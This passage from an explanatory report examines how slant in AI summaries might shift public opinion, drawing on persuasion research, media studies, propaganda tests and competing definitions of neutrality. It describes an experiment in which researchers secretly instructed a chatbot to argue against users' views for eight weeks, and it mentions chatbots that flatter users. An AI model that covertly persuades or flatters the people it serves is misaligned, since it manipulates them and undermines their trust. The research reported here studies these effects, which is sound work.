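The uncertainty in d is much larger. Its margin of error runs from about 0.01 to 0.27, which gives between 200,000 and 5.3 million people even if the whole shift lasts. The billion users are also spread across many electorates. A country with 4 per cent of them would have about 110,000 of the 2.8 million, if people there were reading about the issue at all.

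### Why a shared slant matters more than a strong one

The formula assumes that the model pushes all its readers the same way. Newspapers have slants too, often much stronger ones, but they push in different directions, so much of the effect cancels out across the whole public.

Suppose that k editors each have some slant on the rent cap. The slants average zero across all possible editors, and their typical size is σ, the standard deviation. If the editors are independent and have equally large audiences, the variance of their average slant is:

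> σ² / k

The typical size of the average slant is the square root of this variance, σ/√k. For 1,000 independent outlets, it is about 3 per cent of σ. A single model's slant isn't averaged with any others, so its typical size is the full σ.

Editors are rarely independent, since they read one another and buy copy from the same news agencies. The correlation ρ measures how far their slants go together, from 0 for independent editors to 1 for identical ones. Averaging then involves k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) pairings, each of which adds ρσ². Dividing the sum by k² gives:

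> σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second term shrinks as more editors join, but the first doesn't, so the variance never falls below ρσ². When errors are correlated, adding sources removes only the part of the slant that the sources don't share.

The next table uses the 50 million readers from the example and sets σ so that one editor's typical slant moves a reader by 0.14 standard deviations. It assumes the whole shift lasts.

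| Who writes the accounts | Typical average slant | Net number of readers who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent outlets | 3% of σ | 88,000 |
| 1,000 outlets, ρ = 0.1 | 32% of σ | 890,000 |
| 1,000 outlets, ρ = 0.5 | 71% of σ | 2 million |
| One model | σ | 2.8 million |

A slight slant in a dominant product can matter more than a strong slant in a newspaper, because the slants of independent outlets mostly cancel out. Readers of these outlets are just as easy to influence as the model's readers, and millions of them may change sides, but almost as many go one way as the other. Even if every independent outlet were ten times as slanted as the model, their average slant would typically be less than a third of the model's.

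The comparison somewhat overstates how well newspapers' slants cancel out. If the press as a whole leans one way, adding outlets won't remove the lean, and a few outlets have most of the readers. The AI market also has more than one model, and rival chatbots differ considerably in how far they lean. This keeps ρ below 1, though two companies handle most of the prompts and each spreads its own slant. A model that adapts its account of the rent cap to each user's politics acts less like one editor with a fixed line, and its effects on progressives and conservatives could partly cancel out in the total.

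### Facebook and Fox News

Researchers have measured mass effects on real voters at least twice, with very different results. On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, Facebook placed a reminder to vote at the top of about 60 million users' news feeds. The reminder included a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. About 600,000 other users, chosen at random, saw the reminder without the pictures, and another 600,000 or so saw no reminder.

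Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. The reminder with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the plain one had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 more through the close friends of people who saw it, together 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. The estimate counts only people matched to the records, so the true number may be higher.

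*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. It estimated a direct effect of 0.24 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.03 to 0.44, and a total of 270,000 extra votes.

Both experiments show that a tiny effect per person can add up to hundreds of thousands of actions. But they measured turnout, not opinions, and most people who got the reminder presumably already approved of voting. An AI summary is also more like the plain reminder, which had no effect, than the one that showed friends' faces. Much of the Facebook effect spread from person to person, as the effect of edited posts does in the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, but the formula above counts only direct readers.

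Research on Fox News is a closer comparison because it concerns slant. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) compares places where Fox News has a low channel number with places where it has a high one. People watch low-numbered channels more, and the numbers did not depend on local politics. Among viewers who watched more because of the channel's position, an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points. The same amount of extra time watching MSNBC, a rival that later moved left, had no clear effect.

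Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and how the channels change them. They used it to estimate that removing Fox News from cable television would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox gained viewers and became more conservative. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the swings were "larger than we expected". An earlier study that used a different method supports the size of the 2000 estimate, but the later figures depend on the model being right.

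| Case | What changed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI example, the whole shift lasts | Side taken on one issue | 0.28% of all users |
| AI example, a quarter lasts | Side taken on one issue | 0.07% of all users |
| Facebook's reminder, 2010 | Whether people voted | 0.14% of the voting-age population |
| Fox News, 2000 | Republican presidential vote | 0.46 points |
| Fox News, 2008 | Republican presidential vote | 6.34 points |

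The effect in the AI example is in the range of the Facebook effect and well below that of Fox News. Fox had regular viewers who watched openly conservative programmes for years, while the example assumes a single reading of a mildly slanted text. Martin and Yurukoglu also found that the cable channels could influence elections substantially more if fewer owners controlled them. We would expect the same of AI companies, given how correlated slant adds up.

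### Why the real effect may be close to zero

Political scientists have good reason to distrust any calculation that extrapolates from a survey experiment to millions of changed minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements, and adds nine new ones. Its best estimate is that such contact has zero effect on whom people vote for in a general election. From the earlier experiments, it estimates that a contact within two months of polling day persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

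In the AI example, one reader in 18 changes sides at first, and one in 72 if only a quarter of the shift lasts. At a rate of one in 800, about 60,000 of the 50 million readers would change their minds. If trained canvassers who talk to people at their front doors have so little effect, a paragraph above search results may have none.

Kalla and Broockman argue that this happens because, close to an election, voters already know each candidate's party and have heard the arguments they care to remember. Campaigns that contacted voters months earlier often did change opinions when researchers asked straight away, but the effect had gone by polling day. AI persuasion fades too, and its effect on what people do may fade sooner than its effect on what they think. In one of their newer experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model and professional canvassers ask people to donate to charity.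 About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

People also have other sources. In a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 15 per cent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 per cent for news articles and 62 per cent for friends, family or colleagues. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that people find reasons to discount information they disagree with, and that participants in persuasion experiments are paid to pay attention.

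Most conversations with chatbots are not about politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts the share at about half a per cent in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9 per cent of 4.3 million published conversations, using a much broader definition that includes help with official forms. A small share of conversations can still involve a larger share of people. If each conversation has a 0.5 per cent chance of being political, someone who has 20 a week has about a one in ten chance of having at least one political conversation that week. But political questions probably come disproportionately from people who follow politics closely, whose opinions are the hardest to change.

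### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from a field experiment that tested many of these obstacles together. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

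Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When Velez and colleagues treated the question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation changed the result by 21 points, while the hidden campaign's one-point change was not statistically significant.

A large part of the problem was a lack of opportunities to raise the subject. The researchers had chosen one that comes up in talk about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen the subject mentioned, they added a news story and suggested topics about the economy. Even so, 40 per cent never saw it in the eight weeks. Those who did typically read about 54 words on it in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Lack of exposure doesn't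 explain everything, though, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 after allowing for people who never received the message, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded than others.

This is strong evidence against extrapolating from experiments in which people have to discuss politics. It is weaker evidence against the AI example, which already assumes that 95 per cent of users read nothing on the subject. A shift of 0.14 among the other 5 per cent averages 0.007 across all users, about a fifth of what Velez and colleagues measured. Their result is small for a deliberate campaign, but it does not rule out an effect as small as the one in the example.

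### Close contests, repetition and trust

A small effect can decide a close contest. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. If a million people who use the same model vote in an evenly split referendum, 5 per cent of them read the model's account, and a quarter of the shift lasts, about 700 would change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin would move by 1,400 votes, or 0.14 points. Few contests are that close, and in those that are, a rainstorm or a badly designed ballot paper could matter as much. AI summaries would be one of many possible causes, and nobody could tell afterwards which had decided the result.

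The minimal-effects argument is also weaker outside general elections. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by about 3 points on average, because voters have no party label to go by. Eastmere's rent cap would be one of these measures if the council put it to a referendum. Their conclusions are about campaign messages and don't cover the effect of the media environment. They argue that campaigns add little because voters have already absorbed what they want from the news. If people start getting that news from a model, its account becomes part of what they know before any campaign reaches them.

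Repetition might make up for some of the fading, and Fox News appears to have gained influence as people watched more of it. Velez and colleagues found no sign in their weekly surveys that the effect grew. But people assigned to hear arguments for a basic income averaged only three conversations that mentioned it, and those assigned to hear arguments against it averaged fewer than two, so the experiment is weak evidence about constant repetition. In a separate test on the same platform, people who discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later without another assigned discussion.

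People may also be less suspicious of a model that answers their question than of a canvasser. Most political requests in Zu's collection were practical, such as explaining something or working through a document, and only 3 per cent of the political conversations with Claude ended in advice. Somebody who wants a court ruling explained has little reason to expect a slant. Velez and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. Users of their persuasive chatbot trusted it as much as the others did, but were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. But the chatbot was bringing up a subject the user hadn't mentioned, which is easier to spot than an omission from a summary the user asked for.

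### No measurement of a whole population

No study has yet measured a change in a population's opinions caused by AI summaries. The 2.8 million figure comes from a formula. The number of people who have actually changed sides could be far smaller, or it could be larger on an issue that many people look up repeatedly.

The nearest thing to such a measurement is a study of what people write. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment by how often it used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

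After the launch, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a median comment on either side into that side's most extreme 30 per cent. Neutral users' comments moved left by about a tenth as much. Comments that appeared to come from ChatGPT tended to agree with the post they answered, and the forum became less hostile. If AI caused these changes, its main effect was to push the two sides apart, which a formula that assumes everyone shifts in the same direction would not capture.

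The rise in partisan comments after ChatGPT's launch may not be an effect of AI. Few people were using ChatGPT in its first weeks, the launch came three weeks after the midterm elections, and programs that detect AI-written text make mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked for earlier trends and found none, but they had only one launch to study and no comparable forum whose users had no access to ChatGPT. Even if AI did cause the rise, people can post more partisan comments without holding more partisan opinions.

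Detecting an average shift of 0.007 directly and reliably would take about 130,000 participants with the precision that Velez and colleagues achieved, or about two million if only a quarter of the shift lasted. Facebook had that many people in its experiment because it ran the platform, and the companies that run the chatbots could do the same today.

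## Is it harmful if everyone reads a calmer, more centrist account?

AI summaries might shift the opinions of millions of people and still do more good than harm. In Xia and colleagues' audit, browsers toned down 56 per cent of the angry articles and removed a political lean far more often than they added one. People who read these summaries instead of partisan websites and social media could end up better informed and less hostile to the other side. Several writers made this argument in 2026, and others replied that the public loses something when everyone reads the same calm account of events.

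### The case for a calmer account

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media gave power to ordinary people's beliefs and biases at the expense of experts and editors, and that language models are reversing this. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes him calling the models "a technocratising force" that will "shift influence back towards expert opinion".

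The journalist Dylan Matthews makes a related argument in *Pro-social media*. He calls language models a "converging" medium because they bring people's pictures of the world closer together, whereas a social media feed gives each user a different one. His example is a dispute on X about an immigration agent who shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which many conservatives in the discussion did not want to hear. According to Matthews, Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

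This view depends on the comparison with social media. Asia Times quotes a 2024 audit by Milli and colleagues, who found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users more emotional posts hostile to the other side than a newest-first feed would. Scientific American describes an experiment in which changing people's feeds also changed how much anger and sadness they reported while scrolling. A chatbot user can at least ask for the opposing argument or the source of a figure. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, recommends telling the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

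John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tested whether chatbots moderate opinions. He had them talk to simulated users about 61 topics from a large American election survey, according to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*. His article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reports that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right on average, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. All of them steered hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, even when they had information about the user's politics. They almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism.

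UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable". The simulated users are an obvious weakness, since real hardliners might ignore the chatbot or stop using it. The result is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a model that argued for the same centre-left position in every conversation would pull the far left and the far right towards the middle, while pulling everyone else to the left.

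Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, doubt that chatbots' answers will stay calm. They point out that the chatbots that reduced belief in conspiracy theories in experiments were designed to challenge users, while ordinary chatbots tend to flatter them. OpenAI began showing advertisements to free users of ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in over $100 million a year. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel worry that a company that earns money from users' attention will gradually favour whatever keeps them in the app, and they note that Facebook didn't set out to polarise anyone either. Their prediction rests on this analogy, and they offer no evidence that advertising has changed the answers so far.

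### Foreign propaganda

There is better evidence on accuracy. In July 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested whether AI tools repeat state propaganda. They started with 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

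An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did all three about three-quarters of the time. To compare the chatbots with search, NPR looked at complete failures. An AI answer failed if it did none of the three things, and a page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood.

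The chatbots failed less often than the search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Most summaries still debunked the story, but Google's did this much more reliably than Bing's, with DuckDuckGo's in between. The rule favored the search results, because a page passed if it had one sound link, even though the user might have clicked on a different one. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive and the summaries' poor result somewhat less worrying.

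Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers included useful context and links. But useful context can come late in an answer. Meta AI treated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a genuine magazine report, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

Each chatbot answered only 30 questions, all in English. When the researchers asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate NewsGuard test, DeepSeek answered a similar question in Mandarin by citing Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. The good results in English may not apply to other languages, but these two tests can't show how much language mattered because they used different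 models.

### What people learn, and whom they talk to

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, includes a randomised trial with 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. After the research, they believed the true statements more and the false ones less, by nearly the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search users about 20.

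Doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by an estimated 0.26. The estimated difference between the tools was 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.13). This rules out a large difference in learning, but chatbots could still be a third worse or 50 per cent better. In a second trial of 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter users or argue for one side, and this didn't measurably change what people learned.

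Participants also became more favourable to progressive statements about the topics they had researched, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. A leftward shift after using a chatbot is therefore not necessarily caused by the chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues tested models from 2024 and compared them with search without AI summaries, whereas most people now see these summaries when they search.

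Other evidence on learning is mixed. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, with representative samples of Americans. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people without internet access, but not substantially more than people who used Google. Jaidka and Furniturewala state a less favourable conclusion in their title, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*; the gaps are in political knowledge.

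AI might also help people with opposing views keep talking. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) describes an online experiment with 711 Americans. Participants in each session discussed the controversial topic that divided them most evenly. They talked in small groups for four three-minute rounds and could move to another group. In some sessions, a model suggested messages based on the user's own position, and in others it also used the views of the rest of the group.

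People with the same opinion often gather in the same groups, which the researchers call segregation. Segregation changed little when AI suggestions reflected only the user's position, but fell significantly when they also reflected other people's positions. Conversations also became more positive, even though many participants used few or no suggestions. Telling people to reflect others' positions, without AI suggestions, had no detectable effect on segregation.

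The benefit came from one particular design, and Huq and colleagues note that many existing tools use the other. The experiment also lasted only about half an hour and involved anonymous strangers, so it can't show whether neighbours who disagree about a rent cap would stay on speaking terms.

### What a calm account can leave out

Suppose a landlord in Eastmere turns off the heating in January to drive out tenants who can't legally be evicted. A local newspaper quotes the furious tenants, and an AI summary reports a dispute over heating. The summary may contain nothing false, but its readers won't learn how serious the matter was. Anger often conveys that somebody has done wrong, and moral judgement is one of the four elements in Entman's definition of a frame. The browser audit measured how much anger the summaries removed, but not how much of that anger was justified. Its 56 per cent figure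 could include both summaries that dropped manufactured outrage and summaries that played down an injustice.

Matthews defends converging media but gives a historical example of this problem. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the American televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. The networks relied on official sources and presented a narrow range of opinion. In 1961, the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble. The position CBS treated as neutral in 1961 was political, and it changed as public opinion changed.

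The models also differ on where the centre is. Burn-Murdoch found Grok on one side of it and its rivals on the other. A centrist average can hide strong opinions too. *Large language models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compares 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and concludes that the models' small overall lean comes from extreme views on different topics that offset each other. If so, a model that looks moderate overall could still be one-sided about the rent cap.

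Defenders of AI summaries also tend to equate expert opinion with moderate opinion. Chatbots did well in the NPR test because they took a side, and an account halfway between Russia's and Ukraine's versions of the monastery attack would have been wrong. On the rent cap, economists can estimate how much tenants would save and how many flats the city would lose, but their expertise doesn't settle which matters more. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* reports that Williams compares chatbots to the expert bureaus that Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for citizens and policymakers. A chatbot that recommends a policy goes further than an expert body that confined itself to facts and left the choice about the cap to voters.

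Minority views are at a disadvantage in any short text. Summary A leaves out the vouchers that two of Eastmere's councillors proposed, which are probably the first thing to cut when space is tight. Training adds to this disadvantage because, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, developers teach models to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions. This keeps out conspiracy theories, but it may also keep out opinions that most people will accept in ten years.

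### Similar texts and shared mistakes

AI help can make people's writing better and more alike at the same time. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people gave better ratings to the stories written with AI ideas, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help with political writing also made different writers seem more alike.

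Using several models may not restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

There is much less evidence that opinions are converging. Heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment took sides less often, but liberals and conservatives on Reddit moved further apart after ChatGPT's launch. AI may not have caused either pattern.

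Even people who care only about accuracy have a reason to worry about everyone using the same system. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave the best-known argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They considered two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. If the shared algorithm underrates a strong candidate, both firms may pass that person over, whereas with separate recruiters the second firm might spot someone the first one missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the two firms can make worse hires overall with the algorithm, even though each does better by choosing it.

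Readers don't compete for facts as firms compete for candidates, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. But a similar problem arises if people pass on what they read. Suppose that Eastmere has five newspapers and each has a 30 per cent chance of leaving out the predicted loss of flats. If they decide independently, the chance that all five leave it out is:

> 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about 1 in 400

Now suppose that everyone reads the same AI summary instead, and the model omits the prediction only 10 per cent of the time. The typical reader is better informed, because the risk of missing it has fallen from 30 to 10 per cent. But the chance that nobody in town hears about it has risen from 1 in 400 to 1 in 10, and in that case no one can write to the newspaper, raise the matter at a council meeting or tell a neighbour.

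Competing models would reduce this risk if they made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies. These findings may not apply as strongly to news summaries, since the models in the Senate study mostly consulted different web pages, which should make their omissions less similar.

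Shared mistakes also have an advantage, because a company can correct them for everyone at once. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions. But somebody outside the company had to notice the mistakes, and NPR relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks to find them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources on a subject are scarce. If AI summaries take so many readers from publishers that some of them close, there could be fewer reliable sources for the models to use and fewer outsiders to catch their mistakes.

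### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the dispute is about what AI summaries replace. Defenders usually have in mind someone who would otherwise have followed the rent-cap vote through angry posts on X, for whom a calm and mostly accurate paragraph is an improvement. Critics are usually thinking of someone who would have read two newspapers with different politics, and who may be worse off with the same paragraph.

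The best data on what AI summaries replace concern AI Overviews, which reduced clicks to outside websites by about 40 per cent in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. This doesn't settle the matter in the critics' favour, because about half of the first-page links in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's sample of trending searches led to social media and similar sites. Nobody has measured whether people who start getting their news from chatbots spend less time on social media or on newspapers.

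The two sides also disagree about whether variety matters for its own sake. If the aim is for people to believe true things, variety is useful only for finding mistakes, and readers would need less of it if the model were accurate enough. But John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma" if nobody contests it, because people forget the reasons for it.

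Variety also helps people act together. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on deliberation and should instead examine how AI changes publics, the lasting groups that shape collective behaviour. Eastmere's tenants' union, one such group, collected 18,000 signatures because many people shared a one-sided and probably angry account of their rents. A balanced summary might have informed them better but left fewer willing to sign.

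This matters less for factual questions, such as who shelled a monastery, because the public probably gains little from lasting disagreement about them. On questions like the rent cap, people who accept the same forecasts can still want different things, so it matters more. Hostility can also fall without narrowing the range of opinion. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, conversations became friendlier while people with different views stayed in the same groups.

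## What would a neutral summary be?

A summary's tone, whether calm or blunt, doesn't determine whether it is fair. Journalists, Wikipedia's editors, researchers and AI companies judge neutrality in at least six ways. These usually lead to the same summary in easy cases, but can lead to different ones on a contested question.

### Six definitions

On the simplest view, a summary is neutral if it is faithful to its source and adds no slant. Readers can check this by comparing the two texts, and any bias remains the responsibility of the source's author. But a faithful summary of a bad source misleads people. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave chatbots fringe physics papers to draw on. The chatbots' answers were misleading but looked knowledgeable.

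Giving each side equal room spares the writer from judging who is right, but it works badly when one side is wrong. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) quotes a commentator who concluded that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it was fine for others to keep questioning that. False balance like this arises when writers treat checkable facts as opinions.

Writers can avoid false balance by giving each view space in proportion to the evidence or to expert opinion. Readers then learn which claims have little support. But expert opinion can be hard to determine. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used a model to map the views in research on high-temperature superconductivity. The consensus differed between families of materials and shifted after major discoveries, so a well-proportioned summary could become misleading within a few years.

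A fourth definition of neutrality is equal treatment of mirrored requests from opposing sides. Tests with matched questions, such as Anthropic's, use this definition. The tester doesn't have to decide which side is right, but a model that wrote equally good essays arguing that smoking causes cancer and that it doesn't would pass.

The fifth definition relies on readers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, argue that neutrality exists so that people on both sides can trust the same source. They therefore look for the response with "maximum equal approval":

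> neutral response = the response on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval. A response is on the frontier if no other response would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

To test this, they collected AI responses to 200 questions on 20 American political issues, mostly adapted from Reddit posts. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and rated one response on each. The table gives average approval, from 0 (everyone strongly disapproved) to 1 (everyone strongly approved).

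| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default responses pleased both sides about equally, but the two-paragraph responses pleased both sides more, so equal approval is not enough on its own to make a summary neutral. The two-paragraph response came closest to the definition on 60 per cent of the issues.

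Approval is a poor guide when both sides would rather not hear something, such as what a popular policy costs. Stray and colleagues expect readers to object to misleading arguments from their opponents, which would push models towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. Some readers also object to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the two-paragraph response than for a response that took their side.

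The last definition requires a summary to cover the full range of reasonable views, which need not be two. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with a second measure, validity:

> coverage = views in both the response and the reference set / views in the reference set
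>
> validity = views in both the response and the reference set / views in the response

The reference set contains the views that people support or consider defensible. Coverage is the share of the set that a response includes, and validity is the share of the response's views that are in the set. If the set has five views and a response gives four, three of them from the set, coverage is 60 per cent and validity is 75 per cent. A response that listed 20 views, including all five, would have 100 per cent coverage but only 25 per cent validity. Somebody has to choose the reference set, though, and people disagree about which views are reasonable.

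A text that covers many views may still not seem neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which responses that represented more views tended to score lower on political neutrality. A text can also cover both sides and still reach a verdict. In the medical cases studied in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models usually discussed the values on both sides and then recommended one option.

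### One question, six texts

Suppose someone asks whether raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour would help poor workers, and attaches an article by an association of restaurant owners. The article contains a single forecast, that 300,000 people would lose their jobs. Suppose also that there are ten good studies. All of them expect a million workers to earn more, but eight expect 50,000 people to lose their jobs and two expect 300,000. (These figures are invented.)

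| Definition | What the text would look like | The forecast of 300,000 lost jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the source | A report of the restaurant owners' warning | Is the main point |
| Equal room for each side | A paragraph on higher pay and an equally long one on lost jobs | Dominates half the text |
| Room in proportion to the evidence | A million workers would probably earn more and about 50,000 would lose their jobs, though a few studies expect greater losses | Gets a few words |
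| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | No particular text, but opponents must get as strong a case as supporters would | Leads the opponents' version |
| Approval by both sides | Whatever both sides rate highly and about equally | Stays or goes depending on the readers |
| Coverage of reasonable views | A longer text that includes people who want wage subsidies, regional minimums or no minimum at all | Is one argument among many |

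Careful wording removes some of these conflicts. A summary could report the restaurant owners' forecast and add that most studies expect much smaller losses. That would satisfy most of the definitions reasonably well, but it would include information that isn't in the article. No wording can give the two forecasts equal space and also reflect an eight-to-two split in the evidence.

### Facts and values

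Better evidence could settle part of the minimum wage question. Economists can study places that have raised their minimum and measure what happened to pay, jobs, working hours and prices. But even if everyone accepted that a million workers would earn more and 50,000 would lose their jobs, they could still disagree about whether to raise the minimum. One person might oppose the rise because it harms the people who lose their jobs, and another because they think the state shouldn't stop anyone from accepting a lower wage. A third might support it because they think nobody who works full time should be poor.

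A writer can ask whether the two sides of a dispute would still disagree if they accepted the same forecasts. If so, they disagree about values. The evidence should determine how much space each forecast gets, since equal space could create false balance. Equal space or broad coverage suits the disagreement about values, because a majority of economists has no more authority on values than a majority of nurses.

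The two parts are not always easy to separate. Whether a worker who earns the same pay in fewer hours has been "helped" depends partly on values. Stray and colleagues note that people also disagree about which sources and methods to trust, and that learning about a policy's consequences can change what people value. After reading Gemini's response on the minimum wage, one of their participants wrote approvingly that it "can hurt people as well". Stray and colleagues argue that a model that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so, which would mean that a neutral summary can still be persuasive.

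### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's written definition of neutrality is the most thoroughly tested one, because volunteers have spent 25 years applying it to millions of articles. In the original version of the site's neutral point of view policy, co-founder Jimmy Wales asked for articles on which "both supporters and opponents can agree", which is close to the approval standard. An early expansion of the policy added that competing views should get room in proportion to their support "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties". Those two measures of support could lead to different articles on the minimum wage, because economists may be divided differently from workers and employers.

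The current policy refers to reliable sources instead. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) explain the policy in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*. Most of them work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site. Editors give each view "due weight", meaning space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An article about the Earth therefore shouldn't give prominence to the belief that it is flat, although that belief can have its own article.

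Editors also attribute opinions to the people who hold them, but state established facts without attribution. Writing that "scientists believe that the Earth is round" would wrongly present a fact as an opinion. A biased source can still be reliable for some purposes. The restaurant owners' article, for example, would be good evidence of what restaurant owners want.

Johnson and colleagues stress that the policy requires an impartial summary of what reliable sources contain, which is "not the same as neutrality per se". An article can therefore be mostly critical if its sources are. In a dispute, editors should describe the controversy instead of looking for a middle position.

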